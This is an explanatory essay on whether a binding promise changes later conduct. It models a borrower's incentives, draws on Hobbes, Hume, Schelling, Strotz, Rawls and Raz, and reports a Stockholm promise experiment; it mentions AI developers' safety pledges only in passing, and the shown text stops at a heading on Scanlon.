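# Whether a Binding Promise Changes Later Conduct

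## What a promise adds to the reasons already there

A promise is a voluntary statement to another party that one will do something, and it gives that party a claim to having it done. Suppose a borrower promised in January to repay a loan in December, and she repays it even though she would be 300 better off keeping the money. She may have repaid because she wants another loan from the same lender next year, in which case she would probably have repaid even if she had not promised. The same question arises for states that sign arms treaties and companies that publish pledges, including the AI developers that have said they will stop training a model if their safeguards fall short. Philosophers have mostly asked why a promise obliges anyone, and economists have mostly asked when it is reasonable to believe one. Whether having promised changes what the promisor later does is a separate question,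 because a promise can fully oblige someone without affecting what they do.

### Promises, resolutions, threats and devices

A promise differs from an announcement because it gives the person who receives it a claim on the promisor. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes at length, described that person as having temporary authority over the promisor's will in one specific matter. A lender who has been promised repayment, for example, can insist on it or let the borrower off. Stephen Darwall, another philosopher whom the entry covers, adds that there is no promise unless the lender accepts it, or at least does not refuse it, much as with a gift.

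A resolution has no second party, so a borrower who privately resolves in January to repay in December can drop the idea in November without anyone's permission. Even so, Liberman (2020) argues that resolving to do something already commits a person to doing it, all else being equal, and that publicly expressing such a resolve brings the same commitment whether or not the speaker really has it. On this account, someone who promises without intending to perform is as bound as someone who promises sincerely. The word "commitment" covers any present act meant to settle one's later conduct, including a promise, a resolution, a published policy or a contract.

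Threats resemble promises. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, an online discussion of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 book on bargaining, describes both as ways of making my behaviour depend on yours by committing to do things that will not be narrowly rational when the time comes. A lender who threatens to ruin a defaulter's name may have to spend time and money doing it, just as a borrower who promises to repay has to give up money. But a broken promise, unlike an unfulfilled threat, leaves someone with a complaint, which they may act on. Nobody has a claim to the harm a threat describes, and the person threatened is glad if it never comes.

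An existing incentive is a reason to do the promised act that would exist without the promise, such as the borrower's hope of next year's loan. A precommitment device is an arrangement that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. The economist Robert Strotz described both forms in an early formal treatment, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), where he wrote that a person can precommit "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty for his future self".

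The standard example of a removed option is Ulysses, the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*. He longs to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors into danger, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him when he begs. He still wants to go to the Sirens as badly as any sailor would, but he cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an example in which an option becomes less attractive but remains available. Someone who keeps spending what she means to save for retirement signs up for a scheme at work that pays part of her salary into a fund, with a stiff penalty for early withdrawal and a month's notice to leave. She can still spend the money, but it no longer looks like a good idea. If her employer has no such scheme and she hates breaking promises, she can instead promise a concerned friend that she will save. So a promise can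 itself be a precommitment device, but only if breaking it would be bad for the person who made it.

Even the ropes that tie Ulysses to the mast restrain him only while his crew keep obeying his earlier order. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026) reports a question that Pelc puts to his graduate students in international political economy: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? The man who gave the order and the man now begging for release are both their captain. Many arrangements that seem to rule something out also depend on people who could undo them. A legislature can repeal its own statute and a board can amend its own policy, so it is worth asking who maintains any such restriction and why they would continue to.

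### The test

The effect of a promise is the difference between what an agent does after promising and what the same agent would have done without promising. Comparing borrowers who promise with borrowers who don't can be misleading because the two groups may already differ (selection). Comparing one borrower before and after her promise mixes the promise's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in between. No one can observe the same borrower over the same period both with and without the promise, so one side of the comparison is always an estimate.

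Four quantities are enough to state the test exactly. Let *g* be the gain from breaking the promise, here 300. Let *e* be the existing incentive to do the promised act. Let *a* be the outside cost that the promise adds, meaning a loss that others impose for breaking it, such as a legal penalty or lost trust. Let *h* be the inner cost that the promise adds: what breaking her word costs the borrower even if nobody else responds, such as guilt or lost self-respect. All four are in the same units, and all four are as she weighs them on the day she has to act. She keeps the promise if

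*e* + *a* + *h* ≥ *g*

and the promise changes her conduct only if the existing incentive would have fallen short and the whole sum does not:

*e* < *g* ≤ *e* + *a* + *h*

If *e* is 400, because the future loans matter a great deal to her, she repays, since 400 exceeds 300. She would have repaid without promising, so the promise makes no difference, however large *a* and *h* are. Now suppose that *e* is only 100, and that breaking her word would bring lost trust worth 50 (*a*) and guilt worth 100 (*h*). The sum is 250, so she breaks the promise. If *a* is instead 150, perhaps because the lender talks to other lenders, the sum is 350 and she repays. In this case the promise changes what she does, because without it she would have compared 100 with 300 and kept the money.

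An observer cannot distinguish the borrower with an incentive of 400 from the borrower whose promise decided the matter, because both promised and both repaid. A long record of kept promises is therefore weak evidence that promising affects conduct. Broken promises are also easy to misread. The borrower who defaulted at a sum of 250 did give her promise some weight. It added 150 when she needed 200, and she would have repaid because of it if the temptation had been 240. Any given promise matters only within a range of temptations, which in her case runs from just over 100 up to 250. At lower temptations she would repay without the promise, and at higher ones she would default despite it. Since *g* can grow a good deal between January and December, a promise that would have been strong enough when she made it may not be when she has to act on it.

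The word "adds" in the definitions of *a* and *h* needs careful handling. If the lender would refuse a second loan to anyone who failed to repay, whether or not they had promised to, the lost loan belongs in *e*. If he would forgive a defaulter who had made no promise but never one who had broken her word, it belongs in *a*. Much of the disagreement over whether a given promise worked is about whether a penalty belongs in *e* or *a*.

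Adding the parts together also assumes that they don't affect each other, but they may. A lender who has a promise may stop checking on the borrower, which lowers *e*. A promise can also matter to other people without passing the test. The lender may have handed over the money in January only because the borrower promised, in which case her promise changed what he did even if it doesn't change what she does in December.

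### Why plans made in advance come apart

People would have less use for promises if they reliably did in December what they had judged best in January. Strotz found that people who are free to reconsider a plan will in general not stick to it, even when everything has turned out as expected. The reason is how they discount, meaning how much less they count a benefit for being far off. Suppose a borrower can keep 300 by not repaying, while repaying would bring her 400 a year after the due date, and she counts anything not immediate at half its value. In January both benefits are distant, so she compares 150 with 200 and plans to repay. On the due date the 300 is immediate, so she compares 300 with 200 and keeps the money. This is time inconsistency: the plan she judged best when she made it no longer seems best to her when the time comes to carry it out, though she has learned nothing new.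 Strotz proved that, in his model, a person avoids this only by discounting at a constant rate, so that each further year of delay shrinks a benefit by the same proportion and a benefit *t* years away has weight *k*ᵗ for some fixed *k*. Anyone who discounts differently may find that an existing incentive is strong enough to make them plan to repay but too weak to make them do it when the debt is due.

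Plans can also fail when nobody's preferences change. Backward induction shows how this happens. It means working out what the last person to act will do, then what the person before them will do given that, and so on back to the present. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Once houses are there, though, its best course is to pay for dams and levees. Prospective residents foresee this and build. The government's aims haven't changed, but it gets the outcome it wanted to avoid, because announcing that it will not build dams gives it no reason to hold back once the houses are up. A lender can reason about the borrower in the same way. If her existing incentive to repay is 100 and she has promised nothing, he foresees that she will keep the money, and he does not lend. If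 a promise would add 250, he foresees repayment and lends. So she may be better off for having made default less attractive to herself. As Kydland and Prescott point out, the method needs a last step to start from, so it cannot be used where dealings have no final period.

Someone who applies this reasoning to their own future plans only what they predict they will want to do when the time comes. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. Strotz called it consistent planning and saw it as the fallback for people who cannot precommit. He was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often, given how much they could gain. He explained this by people's uncertainty about what they will want and what opportunities will come up, which makes them willing to give something up to keep options open as well as to close them. This uncertainty gives the maker of a promise a reason to include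 an escape clause, a term that releases the maker under stated conditions, and gives the other party a reason to read the clause closely.

### Is a promise a weight at all?

Adding up *e*, *a* and *h* treats a promise as one more reason to weigh against the others. Some philosophers hold instead that a promise excludes certain other reasons, so a borrower who takes her word seriously does not weigh the 300 against her guilt, because the 300 does not count. Hart's language of authority suggests a similar view. If the lender has the authority to decide whether the borrower repays, her own balance of advantage should not settle the question.

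The objection and the inequality are partly about different things, since the philosophers are describing how the borrower should reason and the inequality describes what she will do. For many purposes, a borrower who refuses to consider the 300 behaves just like one with a very large *h*. Their behavior could differ as the gain rises, because a large enough gain would outweigh *h*, whereas a gain that the promise has excluded should stay excluded at 3,000 as it did at 300. Presumably even exclusion has some limit (few people would think badly of a borrower who broke her word to pay for a child's surgery), but the limit would depend on the kind of reason and not simply on its size. So *h* is best read as a stand-in for whatever effect giving one's word has within the agent, which may or may not be a matter of weight.

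Most of the disagreement about whether promises work concerns which of these terms accounts for later conduct. One view is that only an added outside cost binds, because *h* is too weak to rely on and a promise with nothing behind it leaves conduct to depend on *e*. This idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes and is related to the modern theory of bargaining that *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) helped to found. A second view is that giving one's word is itself a motive, strong enough that people keep unenforceable promises that they would gain by breaking. A third is that commitments mostly reveal what their makers would have done anyway, because the people, states and companies that make them tend to be those for whom *e* already exceeds *g*.

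## The view that only an outside cost makes a promise bind

People who hold that only an outside cost binds put the inner cost *h* at or near zero. The borrower then repays only if *e* + *a* is at least *g*. If she also has no existing incentive to repay, her choice depends on what other people will do to her if she defaults. Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for this view in two chapters of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts* and *Of Other Lawes of Nature*. David Hume gave a milder version in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), in which lost trust largely replaces punishment as the deterrent. In the 1950s, Schelling and Strotz largely took this view for granted and asked how people arrange to bind themselves.

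### Hobbes on words and fear

Hobbes defines a covenant as a contract in which at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it in the meantime. People make covenants with words and other signs, which he calls bonds. He thinks these bonds get their strength only from fear of the consequences of breaking them, since "nothing is more easily broken then a mans word".

So among people who live without a government, covenants hardly get started. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words alone cannot restrain ambition, avarice and anger. Going first just gives an enemy an advantage, so any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant that neither side has begun to carry out. Once a government can force both sides to perform, the suspicion is no longer reasonable, and whoever agreed to go first has to do so. The lender is in this position in January.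 A court that would make the borrower pay in December affects his conduct before it affects hers, because without it he would keep his money.

Hobbes also specifies how large the penalty must be, writing that a coercive power must hold people to their covenants by "the terrour of some punishment, greater than the benefit they expect" from a breach. In this report's notation, this condition is *a* > *g*, which leaves out *e* and *h*.

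Hobbes looked for other motives for keeping a promise. He mentions pride in not needing to break one's word, but thinks it too rare to count on. Fear of God is more common, though he observes that people usually fear one another more. Two people with no government over them can only make each other swear by the god each of them fears. He says that such an oath adds nothing to the obligation, so its only use is to make the swearer more afraid of breaking faith. He separates obligation from motive again when he discusses ransom. A prisoner of war whose captor frees him on a promise to pay owes the money, even though he promised out of fear. But on Hobbes's account of words, the promise alone would not make him pay once he is safely home.

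### The Foole

Hobbes gives the best argument against keeping covenants to a character he calls the Foole. The Foole reasons that everyone has to look after his own good, so it makes sense to keep covenants when doing so is to one's advantage and to break them when it isn't. He accepts that people call a breach unjust, but asks whether injustice may sometimes be reasonable, particularly when the gain, such as a kingdom, is big enough to put the breaker beyond the reach of other people's blame and power.

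Hobbes thinks there is no covenant to break when two people have exchanged promises with no security on either side. So the question of whether to break one arises only if some power will enforce it or the other party has already performed. The hard case is a borrower who already has the money and faces no court.

He answers that an act that could be expected to ruin the person who did it was unreasonable, even if luck made it turn out well. Nobody in a state of war can survive without allies, he argues, and someone who breaks a covenant in effect declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. An alliance that understood this would leave him out, and he would die. He could get in, or stay in, only through other people's mistakes, which he cannot reasonably rely on for his safety.

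The strength of Hobbes's answer depends on the chance *p* that others find out and the loss *L* if they do. Breaking the covenant is a bad bet when *pL* is greater than the gain *g*. Hobbes sets *L* at the value of the breaker's life, so even a small chance of discovery is enough. If exclusion would cost the borrower the equivalent of 10,000, a chance of discovery just above 3 per cent outweighs a gain of 300. But a borrower who can go to other lenders might lose only 360, and then defaulting is the better bet unless she puts the chance of discovery at 5 in 6 or more. The word "declare" is also a problem, since someone who cheats in secret declares nothing. Hobbes's argument is therefore strongest in small groups whose members cannot do without each other and notice what the others do.

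This argument is weaker against the Foole's own example, because a successful usurper commands the army and doesn't need anyone to admit him to an alliance. Hobbes replies that nobody can reasonably expect a rebellion to succeed, and that a man who takes a throne this way teaches others to take it from him. The danger from imitators remains even if the usurper wins, but the claim about the odds will sometimes be false.

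Hobbes's answer to the Foole also seems to conflict with what he says about the weakness of words. If it is already reasonable for a borrower to repay a lender who has handed over the money, it isn't obvious why she also needs to fear a government. The answer is probably about what is reasonable, while the remarks about avarice and anger are about what people do. A borrower can misjudge her own interest and default even when it is reasonable to repay.

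### Hume on staking future trust

Hume asks what the words "I promise" could add to a plain statement of intention. He imagines two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and another whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together. But neither feels kindness for the other, and whoever helped first would have to rely on the other's gratitude. So each works alone, and both lose their harvests.

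Hume thinks no one can cure this by making the farmers less selfish, but they can learn to serve their selfishness better. One farmer helps because he expects the other to return the help in the hope of getting more later. Since people also do favours out of friendship, they adopt a form of words to mark the exchanges that depend on interest. Whoever uses the words expresses a resolution and accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails. Hume says that if promises expressed only the resolution, they would "only declare our former motives" and create no new one. This is very nearly the distinction between restating an existing incentive and adding an outside cost to it. The new motive comes from the convention of trusting people who say the words and refusing to trust those who have said them and failed.

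The account explains some otherwise odd features of promising. A man who says the words while privately intending nothing has still promised, because other people can only respond to what they heard. If he was obviously joking, he has staked nothing. Hume also compares a wounded man who promises a surgeon money for a cure with a man who promises money to a robber. Fear drives both of them, yet people hold that only the first has to pay. Hume thinks this makes sense if the obligation exists for the public's convenience, since the public gains from surgeons and loses from robbers. (Hobbes, by contrast, held that the promise to the robber binds too unless the civil law cancels it.)

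Hume calls interest the first motive for keeping promises, and says that a moral sentiment later joins it, which education and the efforts of politicians strengthen. In the terms of the inequality, *h* develops after *a* is in place. But he insists that people would feel no inclination to keep promises if they had not first set up the practice, so even the inner cost exists only because of outside ones.

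### How much future trust is enough

Hume's penalty can be given a size. Let *v* be what it is worth to the borrower, in each period, that others trust her word. Let *d* be the weight she puts on the next period compared with the present one, a number between 0 and 1. If she breaks her promise now, she gains *g* at once and loses *v* in every later period. The loss next period is worth *dv* to her today, the one after that *d*²*v*, and so on:

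*L* = *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + …

Multiplying both sides by *d* gives the same series without its first term, so *L* − *dL* = *dv*. The whole loss is therefore *dv*/(1 − *d*). Suppose that *e* and *h* are zero, so that only lost trust can hold her. She keeps her promise if

*g* ≤ *dv*/(1 − *d*)

With *g* = 300 and *v* = 40, a borrower whose *d* is 0.9 would lose 36/0.1 = 360 by defaulting, so she repays. At 0.8 she would lose only 32/0.2 = 160, so she defaults. The break-even value is *g*/(*g* + *v*), here about 0.88.

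Her *d* reflects both her patience and the chance that the dealings will continue, so a low *d* need not mean that she is impatient. If she weights next year at 0.95 and thinks the lender has a 95 per cent chance of still being in business, her *d* is about 0.9. If a rumour lowers her estimate to 84 per cent, her *d* drops to about 0.8, and she defaults although she is no less patient or honest than before. Only trust that she would lose for breaking her word belongs in *v*, because *e* already includes the loans she would lose for any failure to repay.

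Schelling describes a way to make the condition easier to meet. Two people may each be willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but fear that the other will cheat. If they split the sum into many small contributions and take turns, neither ever risks more than one contribution. Similarly, instead of one loan of 300, the lender could make ten short loans of 30 over the year, each after the borrower has repaid the last. The value of trust per loan also falls from 40 to 4, but the loans come so close together that a yearly *d* of 0.8 becomes nearly 0.98 from one loan to the next. The borrower would then lose about 177 by cheating and gain only 30.

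The condition assumes that *d* is constant, but Hume thought that people do not weigh the future so evenly. He says that when he considers something he will do in a year's time, he always resolves to prefer the greater good, but as the day approaches, whatever is near attracts him more, regardless of its size. This is time inconsistency again, and it weakens lost trust as a penalty. If the borrower counts anything not immediate at half its value, a loss of 360 counts as only 180, which is less than the 300 she can keep on the due date. Hume concludes that people cannot change this part of their nature, so they have to change their situation by appointing magistrates who gain little from anyone's injustice and have an immediate interest in preventing it. Although he starts with farmers who need no government, his account ends up requiring one for much the same reason as Hobbes's.

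### Binding a later self, and binding oneself against others

Strotz gave this wavering a mathematical form and described its effect on conduct over time. Someone who keeps reconsidering how to use up a fixed stock of goods follows only the start of each plan. Strotz attributed this to a kind of discounting, which he illustrated with champagne on 26 September. He might value it highly because that day is his birthday, a reason that will not change as the day approaches. Plans are upset when he values it more and more just because the day is getting nearer.

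He wrote that it is not rational to keep following a plan only because it was once the best, if it isn't the best now. An earlier decision therefore does not by itself bind the later self, so the planner needs a precommitment device. If the device is a penalty, somebody else usually has to collect it, because someone who fines herself can also let herself off.

Schelling was interested in how people bind themselves to influence somebody else. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled getting the idea as a graduate student from reviews of the book that founded game theory. His 1956 essay gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Telling the seller that he won't go higher achieves nothing, since the seller knows it is untrue. He therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than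 $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

A bet is only one way to do this. An army can burn the bridges behind it, which shows the enemy that it cannot retreat and will have to fight. A buyer can send an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The agent may also have interests of its own. A private driver might not bother to sue over a car accident, but an insurance company has many more accidents to settle and needs to avoid a reputation for giving way. A negotiator can also stake his reputation, as union leaders do when they convince their members that $2 an hour is within reach and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less. This requires publicity, because the negotiator loses face only if people hear about the concession.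 Dutta (2023) treats Schelling's view as a third approach to bargaining, alongside the usual models of negotiation over time, which centre on either a sequence of alternating offers or the reputations of the two sides.

In all these cases the other side must be unable to release the person who is bound. If the seller could cancel the buyer's bet, the bet would be useless. Schelling thinks promises are different because they are made to the other party in the bargain, and he says people need them whenever an agreement leaves someone a reason to cheat. He points out that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued. A company that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow, because it could break its promises without penalty.

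### Removing an option and putting a price on it

Some of these devices remove an option, and others penalize choosing it. *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, the outline of a university lecture, makes the same distinction. It lists burned bridges and delegation as ways to reduce one's freedom of action, and treats audience costs, which are what a leader loses at home by publicly backing down, as a change to the payoffs.

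The difference matters most when the temptation grows. An army without a bridge cannot retreat, however much it would gain by retreating, but a penalty deters only if it is larger than the gain from breaking the promise. The buyer's bet keeps him to his promise as long as the house is worth less than $21,000 to him. If he learns that it is worth $25,000, he can pay $17,000, forfeit the $5,000 and come out $3,000 ahead.

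The weaker device served him better here, because his plan to hold out rested on a mistaken idea of what the house was worth. Anyone who removes an option risks finding out later that it was the right one. Schelling describes bargainers who make binding offers by letter, so each may sign before hearing from the other. If the buyer has bound himself to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000, there is no sale, though a price in between might have suited both.

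Promises nearly always work by attaching a penalty to breaking them, since the person who promised still can. Where that isn't enough, the parties sometimes change their circumstances so that they rely less on the promise. Schelling suggests that two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make it unusable for those purposes. Delegation falls somewhere between the two methods. For example, an agent may have no authority to go above $16,000, but his board can authorize more once it is able to meet.

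### Where outside costs fail

An outside cost depends on somebody noticing the breach. If the chance of that is *p*, a loss of 360 counts as only 360*p*. When *p* is 0.8, that is 288, too little to deter the borrower from breaking the promise to gain 300. Schelling lists promises that no one can check, such as a vote sold in a secret election or a government's undertaking to stimulate exports "as much as possible". The parties can tie the penalty to something visible instead, for example by paying the bribed voter only if the candidate wins. But the penalty then depends on the election result, not on how he voted, so a voter who keeps his promise may go unpaid.

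Vague terms cause the same trouble. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the agency that ran the Marshall Plan of American aid to Europe, announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not yet settled how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling says this made the plan implausible. Vague wording also makes it easier to find a way out of a commitment. Schelling notes that a negotiator who wants to give way looks for a new reading of his original commitment under which he has not broken it.

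The threat of losing trust gives people a reason to keep a promise only if they expect to deal with each other again. If both sides know which round is the last, the borrower has no reason to repay in it. A lender who sees this won't lend in that round, so the borrower has no future loan to protect by repaying in the round before. By backward induction, no loan is made in any round. Lending survives if nobody knows which round will be the last, because each round might be followed by another. Schelling's extreme case is a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The two will never deal again, so a promise of silence is worth very little. Schelling suggests that the victim might confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could punish him for breaking the promise.

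A penalty can also fail because nobody wants to impose it when it falls due. The buyer's bet has this weakness, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The third party does better to accept, and the bargaining is back where it began. Schelling's remedies are to bet with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much, or with a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating. Once a threat has failed to deter, both sides want a way out, since carrying it out would only hurt them both. Promises are especially open to this problem because the person who could complain is also free to forgive, which Hobbes names as one of the two ways a covenant ends. If suing would cost the lender 50 and recover nothing, he will probably not sue. For a borrower who foresees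 that, *a* is zero regardless of the contract's terms.

Sometimes the gain from breaking a promise is larger than any penalty others can impose. The Foole's kingdom is one case. A more ordinary one is Schelling's contractor, who has no assets to pay damages with and lives in a country that does not imprison debtors. A court can't take more from him than he has, whatever sum it awards. A company can pay a fine that has a fixed upper limit, such as some laws now set for AI developers, and may decide to if the breach is worth more. Hobbes required a punishment greater than the expected benefit, but whoever sets the punishment has to guess in advance what the benefit will be.

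### Promises that nobody enforces

The main objection to this view is that people keep promises when none of these costs is present. Someone who borrows from a stranger on a journey may post the money back from another country, and in laboratory experiments many people keep promises even when there is no penalty for breaking them. Hobbes and Hume argued from general experience of human nature, and neither could measure how often people keep such promises. If they often do, *h* cannot be near zero.

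Defenders of outside costs can reply that reputation affects conduct even where an observer doesn't see its influence. Hobbes suggested as much in his answer to the Foole, where he denied that anyone can safely count on others failing to notice. Suppose that exposure as a cheat would cost the traveller 3,600. A 1 in 12 chance of exposure would then offset a gain of 300, and few people are sure enough of their secrecy to put the chance much lower. Someone who reasons this way keeps her word in private even if breaking it would carry no inner cost.

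Another reply appeals to habit. Most people deal mainly with others whom they will meet again, and keeping every promise may be simpler for them than working out each time whether this one is an exception. Hume would probably have agreed, given what he says about education. But if the traveller knows that nobody will ever find out and posts the money anyway, no outside cost is acting on her at that moment. Whatever moves her belongs in *h*, even if years of outside costs put it there. The appeal to habit explains where the motive came from, and someone who thinks that giving one's word is itself a motive can accept that explanation.

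The remaining claim is that people who keep unenforced promises still expect some chance of exposure. It is a real alternative to an inner motive only if some result could count against it, and none could if every kept promise is treated as proof of a hidden concern for reputation. Read strictly, the claim predicts that when people are certain nobody can trace a breach to them, those who promised will do the promised act no more often than similar people who made no promise.

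## The view that giving one's word is itself a motive

If giving one's word is itself a motive, a borrower who promised to repay should be more likely to do so than one who didn't, even in complete secrecy, because the inner cost *h* is large enough to matter when *a* is zero. People who hold this view explain that cost differently. Some attribute it to honour, a concern to be, and to be seen as, someone who keeps her word. Others attribute it to obligation, what she owes the lender because she promised.

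### Honour with and without an audience

In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes describes honour as a "Glory, or Pride in appearing not to need to breake" one's word. He thought it too rare to rely on, particularly among people who pursue wealth, power or pleasure, whom he considered most of mankind.

The word "appearing" leaves it unclear whose opinion the proud man cares about. He may want his neighbours to see that he has no need to break even a burdensome promise. Honour is then his standing with other people, and losing it is an outside cost. This isn't quite the lost trust that Hume relied on. An old man who will never need another loan has no use for a lender's trust, but he may still hate the thought of his neighbours calling him a cheat. Or the proud man may care what he thinks of himself. Honour is then self-respect, and losing it belongs in *h*.

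The two kinds of honour usually favour the same act, so distinguishing them requires a promise nobody else knows about. *Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) discusses a son who secretly promises his dying father to handle the estate in a certain way. Suppose he promised to give a third of it to an old servant, and the law gives him everything. Once his father is dead, a son who cares only about his standing has no reason left to pay, because nobody can think worse of him for keeping the servant's share. A son who would despise himself for cheating still has the same reason as before.

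Self-respect can still motivate the son to keep his promise when nobody is watching, but secrecy may weaken this motive too. How much self-respect he loses by breaking the promise depends on how he describes the act to himself. He can tell himself that his father was confused at the end, or would have changed his mind, and nobody is there to contradict him.

### A taste for keeping one's word

Economists can allow for honour without defining it by assuming that a person cares about money and also loses some utility if she breaks her word. *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) uses this idea to explain an experiment with students in Stockholm. A student acting as seller could invest 60 Swedish kronor, about 8 dollars, to create 100. An anonymous buyer in another room then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller refused the offer, both got nothing. Each pair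 played once. If everyone cared only about money, the seller would accept almost any offer, so the buyer would offer next to nothing. A seller who foresaw this would not invest.

Without any messages, 14 of 40 sellers invested. Buyers offered them 49 kronor on average, and the average investor lost money. When buyers could send a written message first, 16 of 30 sellers invested, the average offer was 70 kronor, and the average investor gained about 9. Ten of those 16 investments followed an explicit promise of 70 or 80 kronor, and the buyers kept all ten promises. In another version, where the sellers wrote the messages, nine of them threatened to refuse anything below a stated amount. Five of the buyers they threatened offered less anyway, and only one seller carried out the threat.

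Buyers kept all ten promises, but several of the ten might well have offered 70 or more without promising, since almost half of the buyers who could send no message did. The difference in average offers is better evidence. Buyers who could promise offered 70 on average and buyers who could not offered 49, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.017). However, the groups are small, and Ellingsen and Johannesson recruited them on slightly different terms. Investment also rose, but that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.125).

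In their model, a buyer who cares only about money and her word will keep a promise to pay any amount up to *h*. Above that amount, she gains more by breaking it than she suffers. Since no seller will invest unless he expects to get back his 60, her *h* has to be at least 60 for her promise to be any use. Many people also dislike doing much better than someone else out of a deal, and this makes a smaller *h* sufficient. Suppose that each krona by which the buyer is ahead of the seller bothers her as much as losing *b* kronor. Giving him one more krona costs her one but narrows the gap between them by two, so its real cost to her is only 1 − 2*b*. If the seller would accept any offer, the largest promise she will keep is

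*h*/(1 − 2*b*)

up to a limit of 80, where the two share the net gain of 40 equally. With *b* = 0.4 and *h* = 20 the formula gives 100, so she will keep a promise of 80. If she had promised nothing she would offer nothing, because each krona would still cost her 0.2. A buyer with the same *h* who didn't care about fairness would keep promises only up to 20.

The example also satisfies the inequality from earlier. The buyer gains *g* = 80 by offering nothing instead of 80. Her dislike of being ahead is an existing incentive worth 64 to her, which is not enough alone, but an inner cost of 20 for breaking her word brings the total to 84. A fair-minded person needs only a weak concern for her word to keep a fair promise, because her fairness already offsets most of the gain from breaking it.

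Ellingsen and Johannesson use fairness to explain the empty threats as well. A seller who refuses a low offer ends up 60 kronor down while the buyer loses nothing, so a seller who hates ending up worse off than the buyer will find it hard to refuse. But a simpler explanation may be that people feel worse about breaking a promise than about failing to carry out a threat, because only the broken promise wrongs someone. The experiment's results fit both explanations.

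It also leaves open which kind of honour was involved. Ellingsen and Johannesson say a person bears the cost only if "caught lying", which sounds more like concern for standing than self-respect. In their experiment, only the seller would have seen a broken promise, and the seller would never have learned who broke it. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, credits them with a formal version of what he calls the commitment-based explanation, which holds that promising creates an emotional commitment to perform. Later experimenters have tried to separate that commitment from guilt at letting someone down and from concern for one's image.

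### Rawls: a practice that removes an excuse

Economists explain conduct by assuming that people have a taste for keeping their word, but they don't address whether anyone has a good reason to have such a taste. Philosophers who write about obligation have mostly discussed what reasons people have to keep their word, without trying to explain how people actually behave.

Rawls was defending utilitarianism, which judges conduct by how much good it does, against the charge that it cannot account for promises. People think a promise can bind even when keeping it would not do the most good. Some defenders of utilitarianism had answered that every broken promise damages the useful practice of promising. The philosopher W. D. Ross replied that a breach nobody knows about does no such damage, yet a promise made in private still seems fully binding.

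Rawls's solution is to separate the question of whether to have a practice from the question of what to do within it. Someone might argue that chess would be better with different rules, but a player can't defend a move that way. Similarly, a utilitarian can recommend the practice of promising because it lets people plan around each other, which it could not do if people broke promises whenever that seemed best on the whole. Rawls says that if this is someone's only excuse for breaking a promise, we wonder whether he knows what "I promise" means, and we would correct a child who gave the same excuse.

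Whether giving one's word is itself a motive depends on what kind of rule "keep your promises" is. If it only sums up what people have usually found best in past cases, anyone who is sure his own case is different can ignore it, and the promise has added nothing. Rawls thinks the rules of promising come before the cases, because without them there would be no promises to keep or break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares promising to hitting a home run, which nobody can do outside baseball.

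For Rawls, a promise takes away an excuse. Before the son promised, he could do whatever seemed best with the estate. Afterwards he can't defend himself by saying he did what seemed best, though he can still claim a recognised exception, for instance that keeping his word would have had extremely severe consequences. This claim is about justification and does not predict that the son will pay the servant, since someone can understand the practice and still cheat. When Rawls discusses punishment in the same paper, he says penalties work like prices, giving people a motive to avoid some acts, but he describes no similar motive for keeping promises.

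### Raz: a reason that excludes other reasons

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, was among those who thought that a promise adds one reason and excludes certain others. The borrower now has a reason to repay. She need not forget that she could use the 300, but she should not let that decide the matter.

A promise can settle what someone should do without adding much weight to either side. Suppose a borrower already has an incentive worth 100 to repay and one worth 300 to keep the money, and her promise to repay adds no penalty or guilt. If she weighs both incentives, she should keep the money. If the promise excludes the 300 from consideration, only the 100 remains and she should repay.

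According to Raz, people can do this to themselves because they have a "normative power", an ability to change what they owe each other by an act meant to change it. Signing a will exercises a legal power. Moving house also changes a person's legal position, but people don't usually move for that purpose. Raz thinks that people have the power to promise because having it is valuable to them. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that promises give people more control over their lives, because closing some options opens up others that depend on trust.

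In *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, Murphy (2025) objects that something can be desirable without existing. If a university's rules give its dean the power to suspend students, the dean has that power even if a faculty committee would use it better. Murphy argues that Raz in effect imagines the laws a sensible moral legislator would pass and treats them as already in force. He prefers Hume's account, on which promises oblige because the social practice is valuable. But he admits that a Humean has to deny something most people think, that the borrower owes repayment to the lender in particular.

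Like Rawls, Raz mainly explains what a promise justifies. His account has consequences for conduct only if people reason as he thinks they should.

### Scanlon: an expectation one has invited

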